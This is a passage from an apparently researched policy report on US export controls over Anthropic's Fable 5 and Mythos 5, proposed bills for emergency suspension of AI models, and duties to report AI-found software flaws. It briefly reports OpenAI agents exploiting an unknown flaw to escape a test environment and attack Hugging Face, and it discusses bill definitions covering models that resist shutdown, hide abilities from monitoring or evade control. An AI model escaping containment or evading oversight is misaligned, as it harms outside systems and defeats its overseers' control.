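A bill in Congress also weakens the government's position. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its rules. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take this as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

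#### The argument from distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue that access to a model amounts to its release, because a foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can extract much of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this.

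Harvard Law Review's reply relies on how the regulations treat ordinary software. The definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code, the form that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code count as a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer count as a release of the model.

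The comparison is limited because the exception covers only releases inside the United States, and sending a program abroad can still be an export. But customers who use a hosted model don't receive a program. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so the argument supports limits on bulk use better than it supports a ban on a lawyer asking one question.

#### The argument that an answer is technology

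Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's answer could itself contain controlled technology. If the regulations control a piece of software for carrying out cyberattacks, the information necessary to develop or use that software may be controlled too. This theory avoids the dispute over release, because the answer plainly reaches the user.

The theory works best for a detailed answer about a known, controlled product, and it does not describe what Lutnick did. His letter imposed a licence requirement on the models, not on any type of answer, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify the controlled items that the models would help someone develop or use. Most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with attacks, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which is the factual question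 the two sides disputed.

#### Other routes

American law does reach some remote services, such as the cloud-based services covered by the Treasury's sanctions on Russia. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Commerce Department's export controls rest on a different statute, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that the department can adopt the Treasury's interpretation.

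Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on its control list. Developers would then know which technical features worried the government. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put model weights on the list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Listing a model would make the rules clearer, but it would not settle whether answering a prompt counts as exporting the model.

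Under the wording of the existing export-control rules, the order was hardest to defend for foreign customers, who were nearly all of the people it targeted, and easiest for the few foreign employees who handled the model weights.

### The terms of withdrawal

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises three commitments by Anthropic listed in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote the clause in which the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision and restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

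In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered staff and computing power for government tests. It had already added a filter against the reported bypass, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

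Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) observes that the letter does not define what would bring the controls back, or give Anthropic a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The phrase "should circumstances change" could cover a serious new bypass or a change of mind. The commitment on future models matters more than the other two. The order covered only two products, but it ended with a promise about future ones, which overlaps with the pre-release access that Executive Order 14409 describes as voluntary.

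Asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which makes litigation software and has staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the order went beyond what the statutes allow. It asked the judge to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion signalled it would seek an injunction against the order's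 enforcement. Legion also argued that the models' output is protected informational material.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. That gave the government an argument for ending *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, because federal courts decide only live disputes and there was no longer an order to cancel. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. There is no public report of a ruling in the case, or of any judge deciding whether remote use of an AI model is an export.

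### Export control in place of a licensing law

The order's great advantage was speed. After learning of a possible danger, the government had the model offline within hours of sending a letter, without needing a new law. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, waiting weeks for a new regulation would have been reckless. The proposals then before Congress could not have helped, because none had become law.

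The speed also left little time to check the facts. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as a newspaper report had suggested. The government has not published that evaluation. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testers, CAISI, examined the old and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified an emergency.

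The order's secrecy made it hard for others to learn from it. The public found out about the order because Anthropic announced it, and saw its terms because journalists obtained the letter. Customers had no warning. Other developers could not tell which abilities or weaknesses would lead to a similar letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

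Nationality is also a poor test of who will misuse a model that finds zero-days. The order as Lutnick wrote it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a Canadian hospital's security team. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish its users by nationality. A licensing law could instead require adequate safeguards for all users, or vetting for access to the most dangerous abilities, regardless of nationality.

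The order also lost the United States some trust abroad. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own models. In Lawfare, Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face but wants Congress to create a proper system if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The June order worked without a firm legal basis because Anthropic complied. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid a long fight with the government. A developer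 with less to lose might go to court immediately, and if a judge suspended the order, the government could lose control of the model during a real emergency.

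## Legal powers to suspend a model already in use

On 23 July 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, members of the House introduced two bills that would give the government a specific legal power to switch off an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the secretary of homeland security. The European Commission already has a similar power.

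An agency that can only suspend models leaves a dangerous one in use until it acts, whereas a slow licensing process delays the model's release. Officials deciding on a suspension can draw on evidence from real use, but by then hospitals and software firms may depend on the model. Suspending it also does not disable any exploits it has already written for attackers.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

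The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts companies by computing power, revenue and spending. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
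| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier |

None of these duties requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. Even registration only requires a large developer to file a statement and pay a fee.

Emergency orders can apply to any frontier developer, however little it earns. But the bill does not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it finds zero-days as well as Mythos Preview does. The new under secretary of commerce who would run the system could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill also requires the under secretary to consider more efficient training, which lets developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

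### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
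- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The $1 billion threshold applies to a "single incident". One self-spreading program that wrecks computers around the world could pass it, but a thousand separate break-ins that cost $5 million each might never count, even though they would do $5 billion of damage in total. It is also unclear whether a factory's lost production is a loss of "property". The bill extends that term to intangible property but not to falls in the value of shares.

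An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now, even if the disaster might be years away, so "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might insist on the word's ordinary meaning, but the bill keeps most early orders out of court.

### Licensed verifiers

The bill would create a new kind of private body, the independent verification organisation, with a federal licence to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains that a large developer's auditor checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework, while a very large developer's verifier also judges whether the company's precautions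 are adequate.

A verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the government at least every six months. It could not block a model, but it would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The sponsors argue in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for an earlier draft, that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece on the same draft, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, gives a different reason for not simply paying the government to run the tests: the tests don't exist yet. Competing verifiers might invent better ones. Until they do, a licence shows that a verifier is independent and has a plausible plan, but not that its methods work.

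Because the developer chooses and retains the verifier, a strict verifier may lose a client. But being lax is also risky, since the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

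*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill does little to set up an office for the under secretary, who would have to write the rules, license the verifiers and review every report. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work. The emergency power has no such delay, so for the first year or more the secretary could suspend models without any verifier's advice.

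Weaker forms of outside checking have already been introduced. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verifiers from 1 January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump in September that commits them to independent external auditors. Neither arrangement gives verifiers or auditors a way to refer a model to an official who can suspend it.

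### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development, release or use inside the company. The process has four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer must first have notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
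2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The secretary must share the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. **Final order.** The secretary makes a full written finding and gives the facts behind it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.
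4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

Every order must state the conditions for ending it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so. The secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

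The hearing has limited independence because the secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified, or picks the officer who conducts the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45, a court might never examine the evidence. The bill limits repeated use of this tactic by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order on the same conduct.

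There is a case for delaying judicial review, because a judge who paused a suspension order while learning the technical background could leave a dangerous model running for weeks. But 45 days is a long delay, and a court could review classified evidence in private within a few days.

### Would Fable 5 have met the test?

The public allegations against Fable 5 in June would probably not have supported a final order. Nobody has published how much computing power was used to train the model, but a frontier system of 2026 very likely exceeds 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether the reported way around its safeguards created a catastrophic risk.

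If David Sacks was right about the workaround, Fable 5 may have given the kind of help that the bill describes, although the bill does not define "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, but it is unclear how the bill would treat that reply. The bill counts only help that is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broad general-purpose AI model. The government could therefore argue that a rival chatbot does not count as a public source.

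The larger gap is that no public account explains how the workaround could have injured more than 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property in one incident. Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence does not establish harm on that scale, though the department's unpublished evaluation may contain more. Lutnick might still have taken the model offline on 12 June, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination.

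Anthropic would then have received a statement of the grounds for the order and what it had to fix. The order could have applied only while Fable 5 lacked a filter against the workaround, instead of depending on users' nationality. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing and the government's evidence. Lutnick would have had to rule by 22 July at the latest, and the order would have expired on 27 July unless he replaced it with a final one.

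The actual controls ended after 18 days, so under the bill the dispute might well have ended before any ruling. The bill would have given Anthropic better treatment inside the Commerce Department, but it would also have made the dispute harder for anyone to take to court. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, could not have challenged a provisional order, and only developers can request a hearing.

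Lutnick might also have avoided the bill altogether with a letter that relied on foreign espionage. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. A restriction based on espionage would arguably fall outside this rule. Anthropic could reply that the espionage mattered only because of the damage the model might do, and a court would have to decide the real ground for the restriction.

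### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

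In June, Anthropic could shut its models down quickly but not selectively, so the duty to build more selective controls may be the more useful part of the bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Required finding | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred |
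| Companies covered | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those that offer access to a model whose computing power would cost over $100 million, and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Appeal to the secretary | Request a hearing within 10 days; ruling within 30 | Petition within 48 hours; ruling within 5 days, and silence means refusal |
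| Court | District court, after a final order | Appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| Largest fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The main difference is the required finding. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires a covered incident to have already occurred. This means that, outside structured testing, a model has resisted shutdown, hidden its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

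These definitions mainly describe a model that misbehaves, and fit poorly when a model does what a criminal asks. A lawyer could argue that they still apply, because a developer never intends its model to help thieves. Even so, a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is not an incident on any natural reading, so the public facts about Fable 5 would not have justified an order. A model's attack on outside systems during a company's own tests, like the one on Hugging Face in July, is a closer case. The company would say the attack happened during structured testing, and the government would answer that the test ended when the model left the controlled environment.

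### Both bills after the November elections

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills, including ones on kill switches, are still in committee. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the kill-switch bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

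## Duties to report software flaws found by AI

After a model is suspended, the flaws it has already found stay in the software until someone tells the software's maker and the maker fixes them. Neither the United States nor the EU has a general law that requires whoever finds a zero-day to report it. Existing duties fall mainly on the maker, and in Europe they begin only after an attack.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Who learns of the flaw | Compulsory? |
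|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Finder | Maker, then the public | No |
| Maker's duty to report | Maker | A public agency | Yes, in the EU and China |
| Finder's duty to report | Finder | Maker, an agency or both, depending on the law | Would be, if a legislature adopted it |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | US agency that holds the flaw | Other agencies, and the maker if they agree to tell it | Yes, for agencies |

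### The AI companies' own deadlines

Anthropic gives software makers the customary 90 days to fix flaws that Claude finds, and normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the technical details. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 sets no deadline by default, which helps makers that need more time but puts less pressure on those that delay needlessly. Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, allows 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces the maker, the product and the deadline within a week of each report, but nothing about the flaw itself. Google also applied the trial to Big Sleep, its AI bug-finder.

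Each policy binds only the company that wrote it. A customer who uses that company's model to find a software flaw can follow a different policy or none.

A simple formula gives the risk of a 90-day wait. If *r* is the yearly chance that someone else finds the same flaw, and the risk is the same every day, then:

chance of rediscovery within 90 days = 1 − (1 − r)^(90/365)

Under the old estimate that outsiders rediscover 5.7% of flaws a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. If AI has raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance is 16%, and at 90% it is 43%. Nobody has published a reliable rate for flaws that AI models can find.

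### Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for almost any software or hardware product that connects to a device or network. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. These duties bind manufacturers, including those outside the EU that sell there.

A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it learns that the flaw is "actively exploited". The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu explains that this term requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents.

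| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer mainly makes its security decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, though small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

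The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting, and that the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

If an AI model finds a critical flaw in a router and no malicious actor has exploited it, the manufacturer owes no report under Article 14, however dangerous the flaw is. This holds even if the model writes a working exploit, because a tester who runs it on their own machine is not a malicious actor. Most of the flaws that Project Glasswing's members found in 2026 would presumably fall outside the duty for this reason.

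There is a good argument for such a narrow trigger, since it keeps the number of reports manageable and thousands of unexploited flaws out of a government database. But it relies on someone noticing the attack. Lbath and colleagues cite research which found that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. During that time, a manufacturer that knew of the flaw but not of the attack would not have had to report anything.

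AI agents make it less clear when the reporting duty applies. According to Lbath and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw in July to get out of their test environment. The duty did not yet apply. If the same thing happened today, a lawyer could argue that an agent nobody told to attack is not a "malicious actor". The manufacturer might still have to report a severe incident, since that requirement does not depend on malice.

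Article 15 lets anyone report any flaw voluntarily. But a CSIRT can deal with compulsory reports first, and the article expressly requires it to tell the manufacturer about exploited flaws and severe incidents, but not about other flaws. Someone who finds an unexploited flaw and wants it fixed should therefore contact the manufacturer too.

More than 50 security experts objected to the reporting duty in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft. They feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that a leak would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws. The final Act lets a CSIRT delay passing a report on. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), the grounds for delay are the nature of the information, doubts about whether another team can keep it confidential,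 and a fault or break-in at the platform. Such delays protect against leaks better than against spying, because the team that receives the report first still has it.

### China's two-day rule

China requires companies that provide network products to report flaws in them, even if no one has exploited the flaws. The duty comes from Article 7 of the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021. A company must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics and possible effects. The ministry shares the report with the police ministry and CNCERT, the national emergency response team.

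The rules treat independent finders differently, encouraging them to tell the maker and to report to official databases, one of which belongs to a centre under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Finders normally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They also may not disclose an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker, so a researcher in Shanghai can tell Apple about an iPhone flaw but can't tell a security firm in London.

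The authorities seem to expect more of finders in practice than the text requires. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the open-source library Log4j, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the library. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

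Western critics say that the rule supplies China's state hackers with zero-days. Microsoft's 2022 Digital Defense Report said that hackers based in China were using more of them, likely because the rule had been in force for its first full year. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the ministry shares reported flaws with CNCERT, which shares them with partners that include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

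This is strong evidence that the intelligence service can see the reports, but weaker evidence that it uses them in attacks. No public investigation has traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a Chinese hacking operation. Security firms also counted a record number of zero-day attacks worldwide in 2021, partly because they had become better at detecting them, so the increase Microsoft reported may have had other causes. The Chinese government denies sponsoring hacking. Still, a software maker outside China has good reason to assume that anything its Chinese partners learn about a flaw may reach Chinese intelligence two days later.

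### When the US government keeps a flaw

American agencies also find and buy zero-days, for spying and police work as well as defence. They decide which ones to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they are interested. A board with members from ten departments and agencies weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against the danger to the software's users. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

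The charter says that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. The public cannot check what share of flaws officials disclose. For the 2023 fiscal year, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws, but it did not say how many it kept secret. Agreements with private suppliers can also keep a flaw out of the process, so a firm that sells a hacking tool to an agency may be able to keep secret the flaw that the tool exploits.

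The NSA's best-known failure shows the harm that keeping a software flaw secret can do. For years the agency exploited a Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue. The tool leaked in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it in the WannaCry attack to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many machines did not have it.

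### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 tries to organise voluntary reporting instead of requiring it. Section 2(d) told the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days (Federal Register, 2026). The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's searches, verify reported flaws, and decide which patches are most urgent. The White House (2026) launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle.

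Reports come in through VINCE, an existing platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and the centre's analysts then contact the software makers. Ordinary reports were to continue through VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That plan soon changed. According to the centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would open a new platform on 17 September and accept reports only there after 17 November.

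The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but there are still no published figures for how many flaws it has received or how many patches it has sped up. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, urged the organisers to measure repair times before they started, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

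Several things could keep Gold Eagle small. It cannot order a company to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes. The Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the centre in Pittsburgh has too few analysts for the job. By then the Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had already set up their own coordination projects.

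Companies may also be afraid to take part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that sharing flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies against some of that risk, but Wiley warned in September that the law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it.

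Gold Eagle's most promising job is telling people which patches to install first. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, calls this "a really important role for the government", which knows more than any company about whom foreign hackers are targeting. Moussouris doubts that a central office can rank patches for everyone, because a hospital and a bank may need the same ones in a different order. Both can be right, because an alert that hackers are targeting hospitals is useful even if each hospital has to decide what to patch first.

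### Should the finder have to report?

Requiring finders to tell the software's maker would help most with flaws that people now keep to themselves. An AI company might find hundreds of flaws while testing a model and have no staff to report them, and a broker might prefer to sell a flaw to a spy agency. The duty would bring some of these flaws to makers' attention so they could fix them, though criminals would ignore it. It would change little for security teams that already report what they find, except to add paperwork.

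The law would also have to define who counts as the finder. When a customer asks a hosted model to search a program, the customer chooses the target, but the model does the search and the developer may have a record of it. Making the developer responsible would require it to read customers' private security work, and making every customer responsible would include students and hobbyists. A duty that covered only what frontier developers find in their own testing would be much easier to enforce, because there are few such developers.

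Such a duty could also produce a public count of the flaws AI models find, which the CVE list cannot provide. A register would show how long repairs take and how often two finders report the same flaw. Regulators could use the rate of duplicate reports to judge whether 90 days is still a safe period to wait before disclosure.

Software maintainers are already struggling with large numbers of invalid reports, as Lbath and colleagues describe, and a duty backed by fines would encourage finders to send everything, including guesses. Big companies may manage, as Mosk found no slowdown in repairs at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, but a volunteer with a day job has no spare staff. A faster patch is also not always a better one. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. A sensible law would require a report only after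 the finder had proved that the flaw was real. It could also ask a rich developer to offer a patch with the report, or to pay for one.

A register would also be a target for attackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The easiest protection is to send the technical details only to the maker. The agency could then keep just the product, the date, the severity and whether a fix exists. Google already publishes something close to this. Even a product's name is a hint, though, and it would help an attacker with a capable model more than one who has to search by hand.

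Officials would also be tempted to exploit reported flaws. An agency that learns of a serious flaw in a rival country's telephone network has a reason to want the repair delayed. If the details went only to the software's maker, the government would hold less information it could exploit. A law could also send reports to a civilian agency and forbid it to share unpatched flaws with intelligence agencies or the police. Countries would have to trust each other to obey such a ban, and China's rule gives them little reason to.

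On balance, there is a good case for requiring frontier AI developers to tell software makers about serious flaws that the developers have confirmed. The case is much weaker for requiring this of everyone, or for requiring anyone to send full details to a government.

### One flaw under each system

In a hypothetical case, a Danish security company uses an AI model to find a flaw in an open-source library that reads image files. Two volunteers maintain the library, and hundreds of products contain it, including a Dutch security camera and a Chinese phone. The company has a working exploit, and the first attack comes forty days later.

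| System | On the day of discovery | When attacks begin on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | The company tells the volunteers and usually gives them 90 days | It may publish early to warn users |
| EU Article 14 | Nobody has to report | The camera maker has 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send a warning |
| China's rules | Nobody has to report until the phone maker learns of the flaw, which starts its two days | The ministry may have known for weeks |
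| Gold Eagle | The company may report | It can spread the word about a patch but cannot order one |
| Equities process | Applies only if a US agency also has the flaw | The agency loses much of its reason for secrecy |
| Duty on frontier developers | Nothing, because the finder is a customer | Nothing |

The volunteers do most of the work but have the fewest duties. Under Article 14, they do not count as manufacturers if they give the library away outside any business. A foundation that supports the library may count as an "open-source steward". A steward has to report exploited flaws to the extent that it helps with development, but it cannot be fined. From December 2027, Article 13 will help the volunteers more directly by requiring a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written.

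On day 40 the EU could receive many reports of the same flaw. Read literally, the Act's test is whether an attacker has exploited the flaw in "a system", and it doesn't specify whose. Every manufacturer that knows its product contains the flaw may therefore have to report it, even if the attackers hit only the Dutch camera.

The Danish company must also decide whether to warn the phone's Chinese maker early. If it does, the maker can start on a patch, but Chinese officials will have the details two days later, while the camera is still unprotected. If it says nothing, the phone's owners will wait longer for their patch. A rule meant to get flaws reported to the Chinese government quickly can therefore leave Chinese users exposed for longer.

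### The cryptography announcement of 5 December 2026

All these systems are designed for flaws that somebody can patch. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No single company can patch them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than the code, so a browser or banking app can follow the standard perfectly and still be vulnerable.

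Fixing this means replacing the affected algorithms wherever people use them. The companies say the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, but a hospital with old scanners and one technician will probably take longer.

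Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the discoveries and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have not disclosed the names of the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

No reporting rule described here would clearly have required them to do any of this. Article 14 does not apply because there is no public evidence of an attack. Gold Eagle has no patch to distribute. China's rules would poorly suit a Chinese laboratory that found the same weaknesses. They allow it to tell the maker of a foreign product, but they make no exception for a foreign standards body, which makes no product.

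Anthropic was much more open about other cryptographic discoveries in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing the December methods, by contrast, could have helped attackers long before most organisations were able to switch.

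But withholding even the algorithms' names makes the switch harder to plan, because an organisation that cannot replace everything at once does not know where to start. It also leaves people unsure how worried they should be. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that on 2 December a statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and officials coordinated their message.

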